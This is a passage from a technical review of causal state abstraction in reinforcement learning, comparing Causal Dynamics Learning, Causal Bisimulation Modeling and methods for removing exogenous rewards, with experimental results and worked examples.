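CDL chooses actions with the cross-entropy method. On the arm, the planner draws 128 candidate actions from a normal distribution, predicts the outcome of each with the dynamics model, and scores it with the reward predictor. It then fits a new distribution to the best 32 and samples again. After ten rounds, it carries out the average of the final distribution. The planner works only one step ahead, so its choice depends almost entirely on how the reward predictor scores the immediate outcome. Ten rounds of 128 candidates also give the search many chances to find an action whose reward the model overestimates.

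### The arm and the coloured objects

The arm works at a simulated table with three cubes. It can move only the red one. The green one is fixed to the table and the blue one moves at random, and both can block the arm. Three markers, included to create spurious correlations, also move at random and never interact with anything.

The state has 23 variables: three coordinates for the gripper, two finger joint angles, nine coordinates for the cubes and nine for the markers. A correct abstraction drops the nine marker coordinates and keeps the other 14.

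The second environment, modified from one in *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), lets experimenters choose any causal graph. It contains ten objects, each with a colour and two position coordinates, making 30 variables. An action gives one object a new colour, and the change can spread to other objects along the graph. The positions fluctuate at random and affect nothing else, so a correct abstraction keeps the ten colours and drops the 20 coordinates. Wang and colleagues tested three graphs: a chain, a "collider" in which several objects influence one, and a full graph with many connections.

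The paper compares CDL with three dense models and with Reg, a causal model from an earlier workshop paper by the same group. Reg learns during training which inputs to use, with a penalty for each one. A large penalty makes it drop rare but real effects, while a small one leaves spurious correlations in the model.

### How accurate were the graphs?

CDL recovered the chain and collider graphs almost perfectly and got 99.1% of the full graph right. On the arm, its accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for Reg. These figures count every possible edge, including the many that are correctly absent. On the arm, 98% of the edges CDL found were real (precision 0.98), but it missed 39% of the real edges (recall 0.61).

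The arm's causal graph has 23 × 24 = 552 possible edges, counting the action as an input. The reported scores imply that about 135 of them are real, so a graph with no edges would be about 75% accurate.

| | CDL | Reg |
|---|---|---|
| Real edges found (approximate) | 83 | 62 |
| Real edges missed (approximate) | 52 | 74 |
| False edges (approximate) | 2 | 12 |

CDL mainly missed effects of the green and blue cubes, which rarely came into contact with the arm.

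False edges matter more than missing ones for the reward predictor. A single false edge from a marker coordinate to the gripper makes that coordinate action-relevant and puts it back into the reduced state, but a cube coordinate is dropped only if CDL misses every path from it to a controllable variable. CDL's low recall could therefore harm its dynamics model without harming its abstraction much. However, even CDL learned a false dependence on a marker in one of its three training runs.

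The graph scores are also somewhat optimistic. After training, Wang and colleagues chose the threshold for each run that best matched the true graph, which a robot in an unfamiliar environment couldn't do. They did the same for Reg, so the comparison is fair in that respect. Reg did better on the arm when measured by the area under the ROC curve, which covers all possible thresholds. It scored 0.89, against 0.81 for Causal Dynamics Learning.

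### Predictions with the markers moved

Wang and colleagues then gave the irrelevant variables values that never occurred in training, and measured how well each model predicted the variables that should be unaffected. All the methods performed similarly on familiar states. CDL's accuracy hardly changed on unfamiliar states, while the dense models' accuracy fell by 60 to 90% in some of the harder cases.

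The main test in the chemical environment was extreme. It drew positions from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1,000, although they had stayed within a few hundredths of zero during training. With a standard deviation of 100, one of the dense models, a graph neural network, still did about as well as CDL on the collider graph. On the arm, a much smaller change severely degraded the same network's predictions. The marker positions had a standard deviation of 1, on a table where they normally stayed within half a unit of the centre.

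### Four tasks, two clear gains

These tests concern the dynamics model. To test the whole system, Wang and colleagues froze the dynamics models and trained a reward predictor for each of four tasks. In Match, the agent has to give the ten objects their target colours and earns a point for each correct one. In Reach, the arm has to move its gripper to a target; in Lift, it has to raise the red cube to a target; and in Stack, it has to put the red cube on the green one.

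CDL learned Lift and Stack with the least data. Its advantage on Match and Reach was small, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those tasks being simple and having dense rewards, which give frequent feedback. In Lift, the arm earns at most 0.1 per step until it grasps the cube, and usually 0.3 or more afterward. A reward predictor must learn this jump from the successful grasps in its data, and irrelevant inputs do the most harm when examples are scarce. CDL's policies also performed best when the irrelevant variables took unfamiliar values.

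Another possible reason is that the abstraction removes a different share of the irrelevant inputs in each task. The reward in Reach depends on only three of the 23 state variables, and CDL removes nine of the 20 irrelevant ones. In Lift it removes nine of 15, and in Stack nine of 12. This fits the results on the arm but not those on Match, where CDL removes all 20 irrelevant variables. In Match, though, the positions barely vary during training, so a network has little chance to learn from them.

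### Was it the reward predictor?

The dense models use every variable in both the dynamics model and the reward predictor, while CDL restricts both, so comparing them can't show which restriction helped. The reward predictor is a plausible explanation for the faster learning because the dynamics models were frozen and were about equally accurate on familiar states. But the planner may have led the arm into unfamiliar states, where the models' accuracy differed.

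Reg also uses an abstraction, but its false edges caused the abstraction to include some irrelevant variables, and it learned Lift and Stack more slowly than CDL. Wang and colleagues attribute the delay to those extra variables, but Reg's dynamics model also lacked more of the real edges than CDL's, which could also have slowed learning.

Separating the two explanations requires testing CDL's dynamics model with a reward predictor that receives the full state. The 2022 paper and its appendix don't include this test or report reward prediction errors. Cao and colleagues later trained their reward model on a reduced state in the same environments, but their ablations (experiments that remove or replace one component at a time) vary the exploration method and the training schedule, not the reward model's input.

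Wang, Xiao and colleagues made the missing comparison in the earlier workshop paper, *Task-Independent Causal State Abstraction* (2021). They used a similar tabletop setup with 32 state variables, nine of them marker coordinates, and learned the graph with the penalty method that later became Reg. In one version, they kept the causal dynamics model but gave the reward predictor every variable. The table shows the average total reward per episode and its standard deviation over 50 evaluation runs.

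| Task | Causal dynamics, reduced reward input | Causal dynamics, full reward input | Dense dynamics, full reward input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 168.4 ± 60.7 | 2.1 ± 5.8 | 1.7 ± 4.7 |
| Reach, markers moved | 170.9 ± 55.9 | 0.9 ± 2.5 | 0.9 ± 2.0 |
| Grasp | 47.9 ± 39.5 | 34.8 ± 30.4 | 57.7 ± 69.1 |
| Grasp, markers moved | 41.3 ± 28.1 | 10.1 ± 12.1 | 0.17 ± 0.44 |

The first two columns differ only in the reward predictor's input. On Reach, the agent learned the task with the reduced input but failed almost completely with the full input. Using a causal dynamics model did not help when the reward predictor had the full input. This is the most direct evidence in either paper that irrelevant inputs can ruin a reward model, although it still measures behaviour rather than prediction error.

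On Grasp with the markers in their usual places, the reduced input brought no clear benefit. The fully dense system had the highest average, but the differences were small relative to the variation between runs. With the markers on the floor, the score fell by 71% for the causal dynamics model with the full reward input, but by only 14% with the reduced input. The arm can't move the markers, so an error that depended on them alone should have cancelled out, like the error about the clock. The reward predictor had probably learned an interaction in which the markers' positions changed how it scored the arm's movements.

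The results for Reach also cast doubt on the explanation that CDL gained little there because the reward was dense. The 2021 reward was 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance to the target. It falls below 0.005 beyond 0.3 metres, and Wang and colleagues described it as "actually pretty sparse". The formula printed in 2022 is tanh(10d), which would reward the arm for staying away from the target, so the "1 −" was presumably left out by mistake.

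The amount of training may explain the different results better. The 2021 experiment stopped after 90,000 steps on Reach, whereas the 2022 reward predictor trained for 2 million. The formula for excess error in linear regression shows that a model with irrelevant inputs can catch up as data accumulate. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, including how many steps ahead the planner looked, so this explanation is a guess. Wang and colleagues also don't report how many times they trained each version in 2021. The standard deviations cover variation between evaluation runs, and training again might have given different averages.

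### When everything affects everything

CDL can reduce the reward predictor's input only if some variables are action-irrelevant. Wang and colleagues include an environment with no such variables. Five objects of different weights sit on a five-by-five grid, and the agent moves one at a time. Heavier objects can push lighter ones, but a lighter object can stop a heavier one if it is against the edge of the grid or in front of another object. Every position can therefore affect every other, and the agent can change them all. CDL and Reg both recovered this graph perfectly, but the correct abstraction was the full state, so the reward predictor receives the same input as in a dense system. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that CDL has no advantage here.

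Cao and colleagues report that their method, which builds on the same kind of graph, learns faster than CDL in this environment. Their graph was also fully connected, so the improvement can't have come from a smaller input. It more likely came from the bonus their agent receives for exploring.

Even rare interactions can have this effect. If the arm in the cup kitchen can bump into the tea towel even once in a thousand steps, the towel is controllable and a correct abstraction keeps it for every task. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) therefore argues that a single graph for all situations rarely offers an advantage over a model that treats the state as a whole. In most individual situations, far fewer variables interact.

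Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) use this in *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*. They sort situations into groups and learn a separate graph for each. A home robot, for example, can ignore the objects in the next room while the door is closed.

A model with separate graphs for different situations may misjudge which situation it is in. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier system, Neural Production Systems, which chooses one influence on each variable according to the current state. On the collider graph, its accuracy fell from 88.0% on familiar states to 35.7% on unfamiliar ones, while CDL stayed at 97.3%. Separate graphs also don't shorten a fixed list of inputs for the reward predictor, because a variable that matters in even one situation has to stay on the list.

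## Finding which variables the reward depends on: Causal Bisimulation Modeling (2024)

CDL chooses variables without using the reward, so in the cup kitchen it would keep the irrelevant tea towel and drop the lamp, which the reward depends on.

Causal Bisimulation Modeling (CBM), developed in 2024 by largely the same team as CDL, addresses both errors. The CBM paper uses a traffic light as an example of a variable that CDL wrongly drops. CDL drops it because a self-driving car can't change the light and the light doesn't affect how the car moves. Without that variable, the car can't learn to follow traffic rules. Rewards depend on such variables in any task that involves waiting for a signal, although Wang and colleagues had assumed in 2022 that this was rare.

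Keeping every controllable variable is a milder fault. The robot can still learn the task, but from more inputs than it needs. CDL can't remove the extra inputs because its reward model is dense, meaning that it uses every input. As Wang and colleagues (2024) point out, such a model doesn't show which inputs the reward depends on.

### Testing the reward one variable at a time

CBM uses the same test for the reward that CDL uses for transitions. It predicts the reward with and without each variable and compares the two predictions using conditional mutual information (CMI).

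A single network makes all these predictions, using input masking much like CDL's. CBM treats a variable as reward-relevant if its CMI reaches the threshold.

Suppose the kitchen lamp is lit 30% of the time and nothing else predicts whether it is lit. When the cup is on the tray, the lamp determines whether the reward is 0 or 1, and knowing whether the lamp is lit raises the average log-probability of the reward by 0.61. When the cup is elsewhere, the reward is 0 regardless of the lamp. If the cup is on the tray in one step out of ten, the lamp's CMI is 0.061, three times the threshold of 0.02 that Wang and colleagues list in their settings. The clock and the towel don't improve the prediction, so their CMI is 0.

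The pan also scores 0, although the robot needs to know where it is. CBM recovers the pan in a second step by using the learned dynamics graph to add the reward's other causal ancestors, following the theorem of Zhang and colleagues. For a new task in the same kitchen, CBM repeats the reward test but reuses the dynamics graph.

The abstraction that Wang and colleagues call minimal is minimal only among those that keep or drop whole variables. Dean and Givan's algorithm can sometimes merge more states by ignoring a variable only in some situations. The theorem's independence assumption also fails for the four numbers that describe a block's rotation, because they change together, but Wang and colleagues found that their models still predicted the dynamics accurately.

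### Why the dynamics models are implicit

The second step depends on an accurate dynamics graph, and contact between objects makes the graph hard to learn. A block stays still until the gripper touches it, then suddenly moves. CDL uses explicit models, networks that predict the next value directly, and these tend to smooth over such jumps when data are limited.

An implicit model takes the current state, the action and a proposed next value, and returns a score for how well they fit together. It can give high scores to "still" and "moved" and lower scores to the values in between. CBM trains the model to score the true next value above 512 random alternatives. To make a prediction, CBM scores 8,192 candidates with the model and picks the highest-scoring one.

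CBM estimates the CMI from these scores by subtracting the score without a variable from the score with it. An earlier method trained a separate network to measure what the variable adds, but that network overestimated the contribution. CBM also penalises sharply peaked scores, since random candidates rarely land near a narrow peak.

Implicit models are slower than explicit ones. On 25,000 transitions from the block environment, the explicit model took about 6 seconds and had an average error of 0.09, while the implicit model took 163 seconds and had an average error of 0.05. With 2,048 candidates, the implicit model took 48 seconds and had an error of 0.06.

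### Choosing variables among distractors

Wang and colleagues tested CBM in two simulated manipulation environments and on two standard control tasks. The block environment has three movable blocks and a fixed one, and the robot has to raise a block to a target (Pick) or put it on the fixed block (Stack). In the tool-use environment, the robot has to pull a distant block within reach with an L-shaped tool, pick it up and put it in a container (Series). In the control tasks, Cheetah and Walker, simulated figures learn to move.

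The experiments add 20 controllable and 20 uncontrollable distractors to each environment. The controllable ones are random weighted sums of the numbers that make up the robot's action, and the uncontrollable ones are random numbers between −1 and 1. Neither kind affects anything else.

The paper first compared explicit and implicit dynamics models trained on the same data, with three random seeds. The table shows the percentage of correct edges in the causal graph, and the percentage of variables that the resulting abstraction correctly kept or dropped.

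| Measure | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Block environment, graph edges | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Pick, variables | 53.2% | 95.7% |
| Stack, variables | 59.6% | 95.7% |
| Tool-use environment, graph edges | 82.6% | 85.5% |
| Series, variables | 80.0% | 98.8% |

A difference of three percentage points in the graph became a difference of 42 points on Pick. One false arrow can add several wrong variables because CBM includes ancestors of ancestors. If the kitchen graph had a false arrow from the towel to the cup, CBM would add the towel to the list, along with anything that had an arrow to the towel. According to the appendix, the explicit models learned more false dependencies, while the implicit models tended to miss real dependencies that were infrequent. A missed arrow can also matter, since CBM would drop the pan without the arrow from the pan to the cup.

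The block environment has 47 variables, so the figures for Pick correspond to about 25 correct decisions with explicit models and 45 with implicit ones. The explicit models' result is hardly better than tossing a coin for each variable. This comparison apparently didn't include all 40 distractors, since that would leave only seven variables to describe a gripper and four blocks, which isn't enough.

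These percentages test the learned dynamics, not the causal reward model, because Wang and colleagues supplied the true list of reward-relevant variables and the models only had to find those variables' ancestors. When CBM also had to learn which variables the reward depends on, it found the minimal set of objects for Stack, while CDL kept the two spare blocks and the controllable distractors. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparable percentage for how often the reward test chose the right variables.

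### Learning the tasks

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the variables each method chose, using five random seeds. They also trained one policy on the full state and one on an oracle abstraction, the correct reduced state supplied by the experimenters. All the policies learned with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. "CDL" here therefore means only CDL's choice of variables, without its planner and with implicit dynamics models in place of its original ones.

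The oracle learned fastest on every task. CBM came close to it on Pick, Cheetah and Walker, and matched or beat the other learned abstractions on every task. Two of those, Task Informed Abstractions and Denoised MDPs, were originally designed for images and failed to learn Pick and Stack.

How much CBM helped depended on the task. On Walker, almost every method, including the full-state policy, reached the maximum reward of about 1,000 within 20,000 episodes, so there was little to gain. On Series, a much harder task, the full-state policy had learned only to grasp the tool after 40,000 episodes and earned about 200 per episode, while CBM learned much faster. The gap on Stack was similarly large.

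In an ablation that fits this pattern, Wang and colleagues replaced CBM's implicit dynamics models with explicit ones, which produced poor abstractions for both Stack and Pick. Learning became much slower on Stack but barely changed on Pick. A policy can apparently tolerate many irrelevant inputs on an easy task like Pick.

Two details of the set-up favour CBM over the full-state policy. For Pick and Stack, the dynamics model had already trained on 2 million transitions, data the full-state policy doesn't need. If many tasks share the model, the extra data per task is smaller. CBM also resets its policy whenever its choice of variables changes, and retrains it on the stored experience. Resetting can speed up learning by itself, and Wang and colleagues added it to the two image-based methods for that reason. They don't mention adding it to CDL or the full-state policy, so some of CBM's advantage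 over these two may come from resetting.

### Replacing the irrelevant variables with noise

Wang and colleagues then replaced every task-irrelevant variable with random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded.

| Variables given to the policy | Pick, as in training | Pick, with noise | Stack, as in training | Stack, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
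| Oracle | 94% | 94% | 98% | 98% |
| CBM | 94% | 94% | 74% | 74% |
| CDL | 91% | 0% | 41% | 0% |
| Full state | 86% | 0% | 31% | 0% |

On Pick, the four policies performed similarly until noise was added. CDL already excludes the uncontrollable distractors, so its collapse must have come from the controllable variables it kept, which are the spare blocks and controllable distractors. A variable can therefore be harmless throughout training and still ruin a policy later, as in the regression example where the range of the irrelevant inputs became ten times wider.

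CBM's results stayed the same because its mask sets the ignored variables to zero before they reach the policy, so the policy never receives the noise. The test therefore mainly checks whether the mask excluded the right variables, which it evidently did.

It also helps to explain why CBM scored 74% on Stack, where the oracle reached 98%. CBM more likely dropped a relevant variable in some runs, or lost training time before it found the right set, than kept irrelevant variables, since noise from those would probably have lowered the score further. The published results don't show which of these happened.

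### A gain for the policy, not the reward model

CBM applies its abstraction to the policy, so all the gains in these experiments come from the policy. The policy learns from the environment's actual rewards, and CBM uses its reward model only to decide which variables matter. Even a large error in predicted reward does no harm unless it changes which variables CBM selects.

CDL's planner, by contrast, relied directly on its reward predictor. CBM's results show that a policy learns better from fewer inputs, but not whether a reward model does. Wang and colleagues report prediction errors for the dynamics models but not for the reward model.

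The reward model also keeps its full input. Its training alternates between using all the variables and all but one, and never uses only the selected set. If CBM drops a variable too early, the reward model still receives it, so the variable can return to the list when new data show its effect. But the reward model's own predictions can still rely on spurious correlations.

A developer could use the same test to build a better reward model. Before CBM adds the ancestors, its list contains only the variables that the reward directly depends on, which in the kitchen are the cup and the lamp. A second reward model trained on these two alone couldn't learn a chance association with the pan, whereas one trained on a perfect bisimulation still could. Cao and colleagues derive their reward model's reduced input from the dynamics, so their results don't test this idea.

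### When the test chooses the wrong variables

If the threshold is too low, small estimation errors let distractors through and the policy needs more data, while a threshold that is too high makes CBM drop variables that matter. CDL's threshold was tuned against the true graph, which nobody has for a new task. Mistakes about the reward are especially harmful because CBM uses the reward-relevant variables to find all the others.

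No single threshold is right throughout training either. The kitchen lamp's CMI is 0.61 times the fraction of steps in which the cup is on the tray. With a threshold of 0.02, CBM keeps the lamp only if that fraction is at least 3.3%. When a robot has just begun to learn, the cup may be on the tray in only one of every 1,000 steps, and CBM would then remove the lamp from the policy's input.

Redundant variables cause a different error, which more data doesn't fix. Two lamps wired together would each have a CMI of 0, and CBM would drop both. The same problem affects LOCO ("leave out covariates"), a statistical measure that also compares predictions with and without a variable. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls it correlation bias and proposes a modified measure to reduce it. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that two perfectly correlated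 variables both receive zero importance, even when they are highly predictive.

The copy doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the reward equals one variable with variance 1 plus noise with variance 1, both normally distributed. On its own, that variable has a CMI of 0.35. If the state also contains a second variable that has a correlation of ρ with the first, the CMI of the first falls to

½ log(2 − ρ²)

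At a correlation of 0.9, the real cause's CMI is 0.087, which still passes a threshold of 0.02. At 0.99 it is 0.0099, so CBM would drop the real cause. It would also drop the copy, which has a CMI of 0. Wang and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that variables don't depend on each other within a time step. A developer could also remove variables one at a time and repeat the test after each one. Once the first lamp was removed, the second would be needed to predict the reward.

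This weakness happens to help the test reject the benchmark's controllable distractors. All 20 are calculated from an action with far fewer components, so any one can be worked out from the others. Even if the group were spuriously linked to the reward, hiding any one of them would make no difference, and the test would reject them all. A single distractor with a spurious link to the reward would be harder to reject.

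Another common way to measure a variable's importance is to shuffle its values and check how much worse an already trained model's predictions get. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (2025) finds that this measure, unlike LOCO, is unaffected by correlation between the inputs. If a reward model gave each of the two lamps a weight of one half, shuffling either lamp's values would make the model's predictions worse, so both would count as important. Shuffling is therefore the better way to test whether an existing reward model relies on the clock, since LOCO tests whether a model could predict the reward as well without it.

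### Rewards the agent has not yet encountered

CBM can only detect a dependence that appears in its data. If the lamp stayed lit throughout training, its state couldn't improve any prediction, so CBM would drop it. CBM correctly drops the clock that had stopped at three for the same reason. Both variables are constant in the data, so CBM can't distinguish which one will matter once it starts to change.

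Hiding a variable from the policy can also delay the discovery that the reward depends on that variable. Suppose the robot has to put the cup on a coaster whose position changes every day, and earns a point only when it succeeds. Before the first success, every reward is 0, so no variable helps predict the reward. CBM would therefore hide the coaster from the policy, which could then get the cup onto it only by accident.

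The benchmark tasks avoid this problem because they reward the robot in stages. In Stack, the reward increases as the gripper approaches the block, when it grasps the block, and as the lifted block approaches the fixed one. The fixed block's position doesn't directly affect the reward until the robot lifts the other block, but a policy can learn to lift without knowing that position. Each stage therefore provides the data needed to identify the next variable. Wang and colleagues expect exploration to expose dependencies gradually like this, but they don't test CBM on a task that rewards only final success.

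Causal Bisimulation Modeling recommends collecting data for the dynamics model with varied policies, because a single policy can create spurious correlations. Training on several tasks at once helps, since each task's policy behaves differently and changes as it learns. The test for which variables the reward depends on has less varied data, because each task has its own reward.

### Is the smallest sufficient state the best input?

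A policy given the known minimal state can do worse than one given more variables, contrary to what the oracle's results suggest. Xu, Maasch and Gan (2026) found this in *From Causal Graphs to Markovian States*, for problems where the next state depends on observations from several steps back. They generated random causal graphs with ten variables per time step, calculated the smallest sufficient set of past and present variables, and trained a neural network on it. In three of four settings, this network did worse than one that received every variable from a fixed window of recent steps.

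Their explanation is that a network with only the minimal state overfits its early data, and that the redundant variables help it estimate long-run values from limited samples. The method that worked best always supplied the minimal state and let the network learn which additional variables to use. It outperformed both the minimal state alone and the full window throughout 500,000 episodes of training.

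The kind of variable removed may account for the difference. Xu and colleagues removed past observations, many of which carry information about the variables that matter. CBM's oracle mostly removed random noise, sums of the robot's own actions, and blocks that the task didn't involve.

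## When an uncontrollable variable really does change the reward

CBM keeps every variable that the reward depends on, but some of those variables don't help in choosing actions. Suppose a program controls a mobile phone network and loses reward for every user with a slow connection. More users have slow connections at busy times, whatever the program does, so demand really does affect the reward. But if demand lowers the reward by the same amount under every setting, the program doesn't need to measure demand to choose the best one.

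Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to take such effects out of the reward. They call variables exogenous if their next values depend only on their own current values, and not on the agent's actions or the rest of the state. If x stands for the exogenous variables and e for the remaining, endogenous ones, the transition probabilities split into two factors:

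P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

Exogenous variables can still influence endogenous ones. In the cup kitchen, the pan is exogenous, like the lamp and the clock, but it can block the arm.

### Splitting the value function

Suppose the reward is the sum of an exogenous part R_exo(x) and an endogenous part R_end(e, x, a). The highest expected return with h steps left then splits in the same way:

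V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

V_exo is the expected total of the exogenous rewards, which no action can change. V_end is the best expected return in an "endogenous MDP", which has the same states and actions but only the endogenous reward. Any optimal policy for the endogenous MDP is also optimal for the original problem.

The proof is by induction on h. With one step left, R_exo(x) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best. With more steps left, the value of an action also includes the expected value of the next state, which splits into V_exo and V_end by the induction hypothesis. Actions can't influence x′, so the expected V_exo is also the same for every action and doesn't affect which is best.

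For example, suppose the phone network has two hours left to run. The exogenous reward is −30 in a busy hour and −10 in a quiet one, and demand stays the same from one hour to the next with probability 0.8. The program can tune the antennas, which costs 1 now and adds 3 in the next hour, or leave them alone. Ignoring discounting, the expected returns are:

| Current hour | Exogenous part | Total if tuned | Total if left alone |
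|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | −30 − 26 = −56 | −54 | −56 |
| Quiet | −10 − 14 = −24 | −22 | −24 |

Demand changes the expected return by 32, but tuning is better by 2 in both rows.

The optimal policy depends only on the endogenous reward, but it may still need exogenous variables, such as the pan's position, as inputs.

### When removing the exogenous reward reduces noise

A learning agent sees individual outcomes instead of expected returns. Suppose it tries each action once, starting from a busy hour. With probability 0.16, a busy hour follows the tuning and a quiet hour follows the other action. The return is then −58 for tuning and −40 for the other action, so the better action looks worse by 18.

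Dietterich and colleagues analyse the simpler problem of estimating one policy's expected return by averaging N independent trials. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

N ≥ Var(B) / (δε²)

where B is the return of a single trial. In the network example, the return from a busy hour has a variance of 64. Estimating it to within 1 with 95% probability therefore takes 1,280 trials according to this formula, or about 250 if the average is roughly normally distributed. Without the exogenous reward, the return doesn't vary at all in this example, so one trial is enough.

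In general, the return is the sum of an exogenous part B_x and an endogenous part B_e, and its variance is

Var(B_x) + Var(B_e) + 2 Cov(B_x, B_e)

Removing the exogenous reward leaves only Var(B_e). This is an improvement exactly when

Var(B_x) > −2 Cov(B_x, B_e)

Removing the exogenous part of the return lowers the variance if the exogenous and endogenous parts are uncorrelated or tend to rise and fall together. It can raise the variance if they tend to offset each other. For example, if both parts have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.8, the full return has a variance of 0.4, and removing the exogenous part raises it to 1. This can't happen if the exogenous part has more than twice the standard deviation of the endogenous part.

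### Finding and subtracting the exogenous part

Engineers often know which variables are exogenous. When they don't, they can use two algorithms that Dietterich and colleagues developed to find these variables from recorded transitions. A single reading can mix exogenous and endogenous influences, so the algorithms look for weighted sums of the readings, called directions. A direction counts as exogenous if the action and the rest of the state don't help predict its next value once the current exogenous values are known.

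Conditional mutual information could measure whether an action affects a variable, as it does in CDL, but it is hard to optimise over all possible weights. Dietterich and colleagues instead use partial correlation, which detects only linear dependence. So it would miss an action that made a variable fluctuate more without changing its average.

The Global algorithm searches for a set of directions at once. It starts with as many directions as the state has dimensions and removes one at a time until the partial correlation falls below a threshold, usually 0.05. This finds the largest exogenous part that passes the test, but each search takes a lot of computation.

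The Stepwise algorithm is faster because it looks for one direction at a time, at right angles to those it has already examined. It chooses the direction whose next value is least related to the action, and keeps it only if the rest of the state doesn't help predict that value either. The algorithm assumes that each exogenous variable depends only on itself and those found earlier. This assumption is wrong if several exogenous variables influence one another.

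The agent first learns from the full reward while it collects data. After running one of the algorithms, it fits a linear regression that predicts the reward from the exogenous state alone. It then subtracts this prediction from every reward and continues learning from the remainder. The regression is a small reward model that uses the variables actions can't change, whereas CDL's reward predictor mostly uses the ones they can.

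If the variables really are exogenous, regression errors cancel when policies are compared, as the error about the clock does. Misclassifying a variable is more dangerous. For example, if the algorithm treated the cup's position as exogenous, the regression could remove the reward for moving the cup.

### How much faster did agents learn?

The experiments compare Q-learning trained on the full reward to Q-learning trained on the estimated endogenous reward. Both versions receive the whole state, so any difference comes from the reward signal. Dietterich and colleagues measured the reward the agents earned but did not report how accurately the regression predicted rewards.

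The most realistic test used five days of hourly data from a mobile network with 105 cells. Dietterich and colleagues built a simulator by joining segments of the recorded data. The agent set the signal level at which users could switch to another frequency band, and its reward was minus the percentage of users with low bandwidth. With either algorithm for removing the uncontrollable part of the reward, learning converged in 165 steps. By then, the agent trained on the full reward had improved only 73% as much, and it needed another 90 steps to catch up.

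In a simulated route-planning task, traffic added the same random amount to the reward on every road. Agents using either algorithm, Global or Stepwise, learned much faster than agents using the full reward and matched an oracle that used the true endogenous reward. They also came close to the oracle in a system with three exogenous variables that influenced one another. Stepwise did as well as Global in that system, although its assumption did not hold there.

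Another test deliberately violated the variance condition. The exogenous return had a variance of 0.235, below the 0.388 needed to offset the negative covariance. As predicted, the oracle learned more slowly than the agent with the full reward. But agents using the two algorithms kept up with the full-reward agent, which Dietterich and colleagues attribute to exogenous state they hadn't known about. In a system with 15 exogenous and 15 endogenous variables, agents using either algorithm clearly outperformed the full-reward agent, and the one using Global also beat the oracle. Dietterich and colleagues suggest the same explanation.

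The regression may be a simpler explanation. It removes everything that the exogenous state linearly predicts, including part of the endogenous reward if that reward is correlated with the exogenous state. On the data used to fit the regression, the remainder can't vary more than the original reward. The oracle, however, subtracts the true exogenous reward even when that increases the variance. This would explain both surprises, especially in the first system, which had only two dimensions, one of them driven by the action.

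These two experiments show only early learning. Dietterich and colleagues note that Q-learning would have to run much longer to find the optimal policy in either system.

### Effects that depend on what the agent does

A traffic light is also exogenous, but a car can't ignore it. Suppose driving on earns 1 at a green light and −10 at a red one, while waiting earns 0. The better action depends on the colour. Subtracting an average reward for each colour would do no harm, since driving on would still be better than waiting by 1 at green and worse by 10 at red, but the car would still need to see the light to choose the better action.

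An effect is additive if it leaves the differences in reward between the agent's options unchanged. A variable with a purely additive effect can be removed from the policy's input as well, provided it doesn't influence the endogenous variables. The same quantity can have an additive or a non-additive effect. Traffic that slows every route equally has an additive effect, but a jam on one motorway doesn't, because it changes which route is best.

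CBM keeps both kinds of variable, because it tests only whether a variable helps predict the reward. Demand would easily pass this test in the phone network, and CBM would then add whatever influences demand, such as the weather. Any bisimulation has to keep demand too, since it can't group states with different rewards. If CBM tested the reward that remains after the subtraction, it could drop demand and still keep the traffic light.

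CDL would drop both if neither affected the controllable variables. Demand would still affect the reward, even if it were removed from the input. Suppose engineers had mainly tuned the antennas for busy periods, so 80% of the tuned hours in the data were busy, compared with 50% of the untuned hours. Tuned antennas add 3 to the reward, but the average reward would be −23 with them and −20 without them, so a reward predictor without demand as an input would rank tuned antennas lower. If the data contained equally many tuned and untuned hours, first subtracting the reward predicted by a regression on demand would give tuned antennas an advantage of 2.7, close to the true value of 3.

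### Later theory

Later researchers extended the idea to camera images, where the agent must first learn which state an image shows. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) defines exogenous noise more narrowly, as something that neither responds to actions nor affects the endogenous state. Its examples include ducks moving through the agent's field of view and clouds in a navigation task. The pan would not count as noise under this definition, because it can block the arm. The paper's method learns without a reward, so it would treat the kitchen lamp as noise, as CDL does. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) avoids this problem by assuming that the reward depends only on endogenous variables. This assumption also excludes the exogenous rewards that Dietterich and colleagues set out to remove.

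Under the narrower definition, noise doesn't necessarily make exploration harder. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves this for coverability, a measure of how hard it is for one dataset to cover everything different policies might encounter. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bounds coverability by the number of endogenous states times the number of actions, even if the noise is correlated over time. With ten cup positions, five pan positions and six possible movements, the bound is 300 however many different images the camera can produce, though the agent still has to learn which parts of the image matter.

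Exogenous variables can't be discarded in problems such as inventory control, where a large order pays off only if enough customers come. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies problems in which the next endogenous state, such as the stock level, is fully determined by the current state and the action. It measures regret, the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy. Over K episodes of H steps, the lowest achievable regret grows roughly as

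- H·r·√K if the agent can't observe the exogenous state
- H·√(rK) if it can

where r is the problem's "effective dimension", a measure of its complexity. If r is 100, observing the exogenous state reduces regret about tenfold.

*Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) proves regret bounds whose main terms depend on the size of the exogenous state space but not the endogenous one. It also proves that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. The agent has to learn how the exogenous states behave because they determine what happens. If they were irrelevant noise, their number shouldn't matter.

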